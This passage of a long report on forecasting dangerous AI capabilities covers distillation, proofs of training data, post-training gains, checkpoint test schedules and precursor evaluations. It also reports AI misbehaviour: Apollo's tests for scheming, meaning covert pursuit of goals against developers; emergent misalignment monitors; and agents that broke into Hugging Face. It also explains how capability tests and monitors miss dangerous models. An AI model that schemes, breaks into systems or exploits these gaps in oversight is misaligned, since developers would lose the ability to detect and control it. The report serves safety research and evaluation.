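Distillation is also a standard technique, and the agencies call it legitimate and useful in AI research. They object to its scale and secrecy in this case, and to the breach of the companies' terms of use. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, and TechRadar quotes its statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

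The legal dispute matters less to forecasters than how much distillation adds to a model's abilities. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. If the agencies are right, a forecast based only on those companies' own compute would underestimate their models' abilities. Distillation is an accepted technique, so forecasters should ask every developer about it, including those no one has accused.

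Distillation data is easy to overlook because billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. A summary that lists only the largest data sources could leave it out. A search for dangerous topics might not flag it either, since a stronger model's worked solutions to ordinary programming problems look harmless.

### Recording and proving what a model trained on

Outsiders usually can't check any of this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they tested the result. Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Two reasons are competition and the risk of copyright claims.

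OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shows why those details matter. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content from the model's pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering ineffective. A forecaster who had read only OpenAI's statement might have lowered the estimate too far.

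A useful provenance record would list each source, when the developer collected it, and how many times it would be used in training. For each filter, it would give the setting used, the share of documents removed, and the results of training small models with and without the filter. It would name any AI model that generated some of the data. It would also cover every stage of training, because a developer can filter the pretraining data carefully and add specialist text later. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is far less detailed than such a record.

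A developer can make its record of the training data harder to falsify by publishing a cryptographic hash of each data file before training begins. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. An auditor who later receives the files can use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the developer registered. However, the hashes don't prove that the developer trained the model on those files, or only on them.

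*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes "proofs of training data", which let a developer show what data a model was trained on. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and commits in advance to the random numbers used in the run. A verifier picks some stretches of training, repeats them with the data the developer declared and checks that the result closely matches the next saved copy. The verifier can also test the saved copies on individual passages, because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a copy does no better on text that the developer says it has just seen, the developer's record is probably wrong. In experiments on fairly small language models, these checks caught many kinds of cheating.

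Small additions are much harder to catch. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 of them at random. If the developer secretly added data to 50 stretches, the verifier has about a 64 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. A few hundred specialist documents would easily fit in a single stretch, and the chance of repeating that stretch is only 2 percent. The verifier also needs access to the data and the model, which a developer worried about trade secrets may refuse.

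Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for access. They prove mathematically that a computation took place as described, without revealing anything else about it. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system for training in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models were almost 700 times larger, and a frontier model takes many thousands of steps, so the method would have to become far faster before a frontier developer could use it.

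Even with perfect proof of which files a model trained on, someone would still have to decide whether those files could teach it anything dangerous.

### Rare facts and general skills

That decision is easiest for rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. If a model needs an unusual fact that appears in only a few hundred papers, removing those papers should leave the model without it, unless it can work the fact out or look it up. They say filtering has been less reliable at suppressing tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

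Hacking is harder to filter out of training data because much of it is ordinary programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, a person has to follow what the code does, notice where its author made a wrong assumption and test ideas until one works. A model can learn these skills from harmless code, bug reports and manuals, and removing that material would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge entirely from data that a filter would approve.

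Models have learned skills from surprisingly little relevant data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They also point out that their filter looks for text about a subject, which may differ from the text that improves the ability and that they aim to remove. Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest selecting documents by their measured influence on the model instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for estimating that influence. For hacking, though, the most influential documents might be the ordinary code that the developer wants to keep.

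The strong audit's 20 percent chance of a clean result for a model that will be able to hack fits an ability that models can learn only from specialist text, with auditors who find such text four times out of five. Suppose instead that three-quarters of the models capable of serious hacking would have learned it from ordinary code. Those models have an 80 percent chance of a clean audit, the same as models that can't hack, because their ability doesn't depend on specialist text. For the other quarter, the chance is still 20 percent. Overall, a model that will be able to hack has a 65 percent chance of a clean audit, so a clean result lowers the estimated probability that a model will have this ability only from 50 percent to 45.

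Better auditors would hardly improve the estimate for hacking. Even if they never missed any specialist text, finding none would still leave that estimate at 43 percent. For a fact that a model can learn only from specialist text, the same finding would lower the estimate to zero.

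## Gains from post-training, tools and longer reasoning

A model can learn the raw skills of hacking from ordinary code, but whether the finished model can carry out an attack depends heavily on what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, tools, longer reasoning and specialised fine-tuning can each add ability that a predicted pretraining loss doesn't reflect, so a forecast made for the pretrained model is normally too low for the finished one.

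### Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

The clearest evidence comes from Kaplan, who set OpenAI's published losses beside each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report these figures:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
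| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who knew only the models' losses would have expected GPT-4o, o1 and o3 to be about equally capable, but their scores span 22 points. That gap is large, given that the best score on the public version of the index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, rose by less than 2 points between March 2023 and April 2024. The forecaster would even have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, because its loss was lower, but it scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but oaoage gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140.

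*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. But the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 learned to reason through reinforcement learning and then use more compute on every answer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers temporarily stopped scaling up pretraining and applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to models they had already pretrained. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss curve that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

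### Where the gains come from

Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that scores well, so the model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to strengthen. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 2 percent chance of solving it even once in 16 training attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring how often a pretrained model produces a complete solution when given many attempts, and how well it performs each component skill separately. A model that does well on both will probably become reliable through reinforcement learning. One that lacks the component skills probably needs other training first. The hardest case to forecast is a model that has all the skills but never combines them. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, such models could fail to improve at all under reinforcement learning, because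 they never produced a complete solution for the grader to reward. After a modest amount of training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains. If a pretrained model can do every step of an attack but never completes one, its failure is therefore weak evidence that it will still fail after further training.

Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. Qu cites work by Yue and colleagues in which pretrained models, given enough attempts, matched versions trained with reinforcement learning. If that always held, a forecaster could find the upper limit of a finished model's ability by giving the pretrained model a thousand attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that it often holds but not always. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 math problems.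 On most math tests, the trained model solved more problems than the pretrained one at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the pretrained model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent at the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024, so a limit based on the pretrained model would have been 17 points too low.

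Cheng and colleagues also gave two different models the same math training, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a gain in mathematics alone whether a model will also get better at hacking.

Tools help mainly by letting a model detect its mistakes. A model that can run code can test an exploit, read the error message and try again. If tools let it catch and fix half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 90 to 95 percent, which raises its success rate on a ten-step attack from 35 to 60 percent. The software around a model can also store its notes or divide the work among several copies, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did for themselves.

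More computing at the time of use can allow longer reasoning or more attempts. The pretrained model's score on BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 34 percent without further training when it was given 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of one. Extra attempts are most useful to someone who can tell which one worked. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in succeeded, while someone following an AI model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong. The forecast should state a computing budget per task, and the forecaster should check how fast scores rise with it, because computing that only a government can afford this year may be cheap later.

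Of these gains, developers have the least control over those from specialised fine-tuning once they have published a model's weights. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to make abilities appear early in small models, and anyone who downloads a model can do the same for other purposes. The specialised model may score lower than the original on general benchmarks. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on worked math solutions, its scores fell across the other areas they tested.

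### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

A developer that plans to use more reinforcement learning than before needs to know how much more it will gain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to training runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems a model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before it. A is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the share rises.

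In their largest test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated performance ceiling varied by only about 2 percentage points.

However, the ceiling depends on the training recipe. With an earlier version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. So the curve can predict how a run will continue, but not what the same model could achieve with a better recipe.

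Doubling the compute is also a mild test, since Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The table shows two curves that a developer might fit to the same run after 10,000 GPU-hours. Both start at 20 percent.

| GPU-hours | Curve with a 60% ceiling | Curve with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
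| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 65.7% |

The curves are still so close at 20,000 hours that ordinary noise could hide the difference, but they are 9 points apart at 100,000 hours.

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with real data when they fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits looked almost the same over that range. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on math and code levelled off, in line with the S-curve. Predictions worked well for math tests but were less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to what a hacker does. Khatri and colleagues had fitted and checked their curves mainly on problems from the same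 collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

A forecaster may also want to predict the result of reinforcement learning before it begins. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, which took little enough compute for them to try 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower loss after pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. At the highest compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss predicted their ranking on puzzles almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99 in magnitude). Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern.

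These results are compatible with Kaplan's comparison. Loss predicted the outcome very well when Shen and colleagues kept the post-training recipe fixed, but it predicted almost nothing when OpenAI changed its recipe between GPT-4o and o3. A developer can therefore apply the relationship between loss and the finished model's ability from its last model to a new one only to the extent that it plans to post-train the new one in the same way.

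### The best result reachable with a given amount of compute

A forecaster who doesn't know the future post-training recipe can estimate how much the best existing recipes get out of a given amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used scores from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve relating the scores of post-trained models to the pretraining compute of their base models, so that about 98 percent of the scores would fall below the curve. At 10^24 operations of pretraining compute, the curve is at 54 percent on a set of hard math problems and 42 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

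Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period's models held for models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so one fitted to older models was too low.

They also compared the boundary with the scores of models that had only been pretrained. These models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that forecasters should allow for small gains from post-training in recalling facts about viruses and large gains in planning and carrying out an attack, though neither task was among the six benchmarks.

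An upper boundary suits safety forecasts better than an average because the average includes many models that people tuned badly or for some other purpose. A frontier developer or a determined attacker will do better post-training than that. Forecasting too high also does much less harm than forecasting too low, because it leads the developer to prepare protections early, while a low forecast may leave a dangerous model running without them. Even if the boundary is correct, some models can exceed it. If people make 200 adapted versions of a model and the 98 percent figure applies to them, about four will score above the line.

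The method has two serious gaps for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary on later models only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so the test gives no evidence about a planned model larger than all of them. The method also needs thousands of scores, which nobody has for tests of weapons design or network intrusion. A safety team would have to use the shape of the curve from ordinary benchmarks or settle for the best result among the few models it has tested thoroughly.

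### Writing down the allowance

A forecast built on older models also has to allow for improvements in post-training since those models came out. Ivanov estimated these improvements from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its loss after pretraining, corrected for differences between tokenizers. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so the rate at equal loss was 52 percent of the rate at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

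If the planned model will be finished nine months after the models used to link loss to ability, this rate adds about 5 points to its predicted score. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not transfer to closed models such as Claude and GPT, especially if developers agreed to limit loss and put all their effort into post-training and longer reasoning. The sample also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. Release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months.

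For a single capability, it is better to measure the gain on a previous model. Suppose a developer's last model completed 5 percent of a set of hacking exercises straight after pretraining and 25 percent when finished and equipped with tools. Its odds of success rose from 1:19 to 1:3, or by a factor of 6.3. If small training runs suggest that the planned model will complete 10 percent after pretraining, the allowance might look like this:

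| What the forecast includes | Odds multiplied by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | | 10% |
| Post-training and tools as good as the last model's | 6.3 | 41% |
| More reinforcement learning than last time | 1.5 | 51% |
| Methods that people discover in the year after release | 2 | 68% |

The factor of 6.3 covers reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning together. Measuring them separately and multiplying the results would count some gains twice, since models learn to use tools and to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Applying the factor to the odds is an assumption. Adding the last model's 20-point gain to the 10 percent would give 30 percent instead of 41, and applying its fivefold increase would give 50. Results from a few earlier models would show which of the three methods has worked best.

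The factors in the last two rows are guesses. If each were twice as large, the final forecast would be 89 percent. Listing them separately at least lets the developer see which assumption failed if the forecast is wrong, and update one row when something changes.

A reasonable allowance can become too small within a year, as GPT-4o shows. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later. At Ivanov's rate, eleven months of better post-training would have added about 6 points at equal loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the index, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. Ivanov's rate doesn't include the jump that came from learning to reason at length, because all of the models in his sample could already do so.

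An allowance based on recent models covers only steady improvement in known methods. When someone finds a new method, developers have to redo the forecast for released models as well as planned ones. They can't restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded, so the forecast for an open-weight model needs a much larger allowance before release.

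## Revising the forecast during training and testing

Once training begins, developers can start replacing the guesses in such an allowance with measurements. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and can test each one. The cheapest check is to compare a checkpoint's loss with the loss that the scaling law predicted for that point in the run. If the loss is lower than predicted, the recipe is better than assumed, and the forecaster should raise every estimate that depends on loss. Testing for the dangerous capability itself gives more direct evidence but takes longer and costs more.

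A checkpoint's result shouldn't simply replace the first forecast, because it has errors of its own. Suppose the forecast before training was that the finished model would score 45 on a hacking test, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. Halfway through training, the checkpoints point to a final score of 57, with a typical error of 5. If the two errors are independent, the forecaster should weight each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives the checkpoints four times the weight:

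(45 × 1 + 57 × 4) / 5 = 54.6

The typical error of the combined estimate is about 4.5 points. If the threshold is 60 and errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching it rises from 7 percent to 11 percent. The increase is small, even though the forecast went up by almost ten points, because the new estimate is also much more certain. But the errors in the two estimates may not be independent. If weak elicitation made both estimates 5 points too low, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 46 percent.

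Checkpoints also tend to make a model look weaker than it will be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, explains that the later stages of fine-tuning haven't happened yet and that performance may not rise steadily with compute in the middle of a run. Loss drops noticeably when the learning rate is lowered near the end of a run, so a checkpoint a quarter of the way through is usually worse than a finished model that used the same compute. Anthropic therefore committed to fine-tuning its checkpoints before testing them. A developer can also lower the learning rate early on a copy of the checkpoint, then test the copy while the main run continues.

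### How often to test

Suppose a developer sets an alert at 40 points on a test and the threshold at 60. The score rises by 12 points with each doubling of effective compute, and testers check the model after every fourfold increase, or two doublings. The score can therefore rise by 24 points between checks, so a model that scores just below 40 at one check could pass 60 before the next.

In a 100-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, two consecutive tests would fall on days 25 and 100. If the model scores 38 on day 25, it triggers no alert. It then passes the alert level of 40 on day 28 and the threshold of 60 on day 89, and scores 62 on day 100. By then the developer has had a model above the threshold for 11 days without knowing it. A model will cross the threshold between tests without an alert whenever its last score below the alert level is between 36 and 40. If that score is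 equally likely to fall anywhere in the 24 points below the alert level, the chance of this happening is one in six.

To prevent this, the developer can test more often or set the alert lower. Let A be the alert, T the threshold, g the gain per doubling and r the growth in effective compute between tests. The alert will come no later than the threshold if

g · log₂(r) ≤ T − A

With the numbers above, r can be at most 2^(20/12), or about 3.2. But this only guarantees an alert by the moment the model reaches the threshold. The developer also needs to allow for a test that reads too low by e points, and for compute growing by a factor d while the testers work and the developer responds:

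g · log₂(r · d) + e ≤ T − A

| What the margin has to cover | Longest interval with the alert at 40 | Highest alert with a test at every fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests only | 3.2 times | 36 |
| The test may also read 5 points too low | 2.4 times | 31 |
| Compute may also grow by 30 percent before the developer acts | 1.8 times | 26 |

All of these figures assume a gain of 12 points per doubling. If the gain is 18 points, even the condition in the top row requires a test at every 2.2-fold increase, or an alert at 24. Scores that follow an S-curve rise fastest in the middle, so the developer should plan for the steepest plausible rise instead of the average one.

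Each fourfold increase in compute takes much longer than the one before. In the 100-day run, the last one takes 75 days, which leaves plenty of time for another test. A test on day 50 would have given a score of 50, almost six weeks before the model crossed the threshold. But if that test took a month and training continued, the result would arrive on day 80, when the model could already score 58. A rough test that takes a day is more useful here than a thorough one that takes a month. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for running a simple test first and a thorough one only if the simple test showed warning signs.

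Under that policy, Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aim for a sixfold safety margin. In the example above, a sixfold margin is 31 points, which puts the alert at 29. A model just below the alert could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still need another 1.5-fold increase to reach the threshold. This leaves about 7 points for measurement error and growth during testing, a little less than the bottom row of the table requires.

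Like added compute, fine-tuning and tools can raise scores, so Anthropic also planned to test for gains from them every three months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lengthened the interval to six months, using calendar time because the company could not measure those gains directly. The policy also had testers informally forecast how the model would do in the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. This makes sense because a fixed interval between tests is most dangerous when the last score was close to the threshold.

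Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead promises a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic will also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Because these are deadlines for publication, and the company may test much more often, an outsider can't use them in the inequality above in place of the 2023 figures. Google DeepMind (2024) set a goal, without numbers, of running early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reaches a threshold. The European code also calls for lighter evaluations at suitable points during training, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

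### Tests that miss what they look for

The inequality assumes that a test will reveal a model's ability to within a few points. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, consider tests that may miss it altogether. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity r(u) at each level u. If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that testers miss the crossing is

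exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

The chance of missing a dangerous model depends on how sensitive the tests are above the threshold. Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. If the tests are fairly weak but equally sensitive at every level, even a model at the top of the scale has just under a 10 percent chance of going unnoticed. That chance rises to 40 percent if sensitivity drops sharply above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, and it exceeds 80 percent if the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range.

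These numbers are only illustrations, and real dangers can't be measured on a single scale. Still, the example shows that testers who spend their whole budget on easy early-warning tests could follow an AI model closely up to the threshold and then lose track of it. If they concentrated on the hardest tests, they would underestimate the model's progress until it was already dangerous.

### Whether precursors come first

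Developers often set an alert on a precursor capability because models still score zero on the dangerous task itself. The alert is useful only if the precursor appears early enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that nobody has good grounds for assuming it will. The dangerous capability might follow the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test. The two might also appear together if a single improvement produces both, in which case testing more often wouldn't help.

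They also describe a large, sudden improvement. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. At 12 points per doubling of compute, that 66-point gain is equivalent to using about 45 times as much compute, far more than any margin in the table would cover. Such software could improve a precursor and a dangerous ability on the same day.

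Barnett and Thiergart consider this less serious for misuse by people, because a thorough test of the finished model could still catch the ability before release. It is more serious for a model that could do damage by itself during training or internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed.

One reply is to choose precursors that the dangerous task requires. If an attack requires finding an unknown software flaw, a model that can't find such flaws can't complete it. Anthropic used this reasoning in its 2025 policy, which treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automating AI research. Anthropic considered a model's failure at those tasks enough to rule out the more advanced ability. A necessary ability can't develop after the one that depends on it, though both may develop together. The forecaster may also be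 wrong about what is necessary, since a model may find another way to do the task.

Researchers can also use existing models to find out which precursors have predictive value. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built short, automatically generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software. Three other short tests had correlations above 0.8. A model that used such tests predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars. These results suggest that a test that costs little to run can stand in for an expensive one. They don't show that adaptability develops before the ability to fix software, because a high correlation means only that the same agents do well on both tests.

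Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest against the claim that a model without the precursor must be safe. The appearance of a precursor is still a good reason to prepare, even if nobody knows how soon the dangerous ability will follow.

### Apollo's check of its own precursor tests

The best-documented check of precursor tests gave discouraging results. In May 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote tests for two precursors of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. The precursors were the ability to reason about oneself and the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' results on the precursor and scheming tests, with 100 runs of each test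 per model.

Apollo looked for pairs of cut-off scores where no model below the precursor cut-off scored above the scheming cut-off, so that the precursor score would have worked as a warning. Some pairs rarely missed a model, but often only because the scheming cut-off was so high that almost no model could reach it. Many of the more useful pairs missed models. Apollo also tried to predict scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line, but it fit poorly.

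The precursor tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. The easy tests were somewhat useful for predicting scheming scores, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a filter kept scrambling. The easy version explained the filter and gave the location of its word list. In the hard version, the model had to notice that something was altering its output, and even very capable models often failed to check. Scores on a hard test that depends on one unusual insight can stay at zero while the ability the test is meant to predict improves.

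Apollo also measured the correlation between general ability and scores on each set of tests. It was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Squaring these figures suggests that general ability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only a sixth in scheming scores. This helps explain why the precursor tests predicted scheming scores so badly. They largely measured how capable a model was, while the scheming tests partly measured what it was inclined to do.

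The result is therefore weaker evidence against precursors of hacking or laboratory skills, where inclination matters less. Apollo called its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warned against drawing broad conclusions from it. But it judged the precursor tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, and it advised testers to measure the capability of concern directly wherever they can. Other testers could run the same check on their own precursor tests with little extra work, since they already have the scores.

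### Forecasting when an ability will appear

A precursor can be something inside the model as well as a test score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied a precursor of induction, which here means continuing a repeated sequence. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, the model predicts "B" the next time "A" appears. Researchers already knew that models first develop a component that looks back one token. Howe tested whether the appearance of this component could predict when induction would follow.

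Howe trained 30 small two-layer language models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting conditions. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. One component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15 percent of training, and the models developed the two in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm triggered by training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

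After calibrating the method on 15 of the models, Howe predicted a window of about 300 steps for each of the other 15, and induction appeared inside the window every time. The windows are narrow, but guessing step 6,525 for all 30 models would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Howe then applied the rule, without changing it, to new models. It was right for all 10 models with a different size and less repetition in their training text, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different language.

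To measure false alarms, Howe trained other models that could never learn induction, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then designed a language in which looking back one token was useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all 10 models that couldn't learn induction. Howe fixed this by requiring a small improvement in behaviour at the same time as the internal signal. The combined alarm did not go off in any of 33 such models, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

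The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when training conditions changed. Halving the learning rate (how much each step adjusts the weights) more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better, placing induction at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the rule predicts induction at about step 5,950, and Howe's range runs from 5,550 to 6,800. In a final test on five new models, induction always appeared within the predicted range.

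Howe also examined public models with up to a billion parameters, from the Pythia family and two generations of the OLMo family. The component came before induction in all three groups. This suggests that the order isn't limited to tiny models, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the timing, because each public model is a single run with few saved checkpoints and the Pythia models all learned induction after about the same amount of text.

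Howe doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models. Induction, unusually, has a known internal precursor, and nobody has found one for building an exploit or planning an attack. A frontier developer also trains one large model, with no similar models on which to calibrate a rule. In related experiments on small networks, Howe tuned an alarm to avoid false alarms on ordinary runs, but it stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed, and frontier developers change their methods with almost every model.

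Even if the same proportion held at the frontier, the alarm for an ability that appears on day 89 of a run would come only about two weeks earlier, around day 75. That is enough time to pause the run, but OpenAI's security work for Astra took longer.

Some monitors mostly detect a change as it happens. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested one for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more widely. The study used 468 checkpoints and counted a run as dangerous once the rate of misbehaviour passed 6 percent. In the 24 runs that passed this threshold and set off an alarm, the alarm came before the threshold was passed in 4, at that point in 16 and afterwards in 4. The false-alarm rate was only 2 percent, so a developer could use the monitor to stop a run promptly. But because most alarms weren't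 early, the developer couldn't count on it for advance warning.

### From a thousand test queries to a hundred thousand

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that testers never see it but users do. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will do so. A test with 1,000 such queries would find nothing 99 percent of the time.

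Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Instead of recording whether each query produced a harmful response, they measured the probability that it would. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict how high the probability would be for the most dangerous query in a much larger set. If p(n) is that probability among n queries, the formula is

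−log(−log p(n)) = c + d · log(n)

where c and d are fitted values. In practice, this means that the negative logarithm of p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability of a harmful response is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in 10,000, which is roughly what the worst of 100 queries would show. The negative natural logarithm of the highest probability then falls from 9.2 for 100 queries to 6.9 for 1,000, a drop of a quarter. If each further tenfold increase in queries does the same, the logarithm falls to 5.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.9 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the harmful response about 2 percent of the time, 20 times as often as the worst query in the test.

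Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. A factor of ten is still a wide range, since the true figure in the example above could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent.

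Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular answer, which a developer can calculate quickly from the model. Real users could get the same information in many different wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes much more computation, and it may be impractical for an agent that needs hours for each attempt at a break-in.

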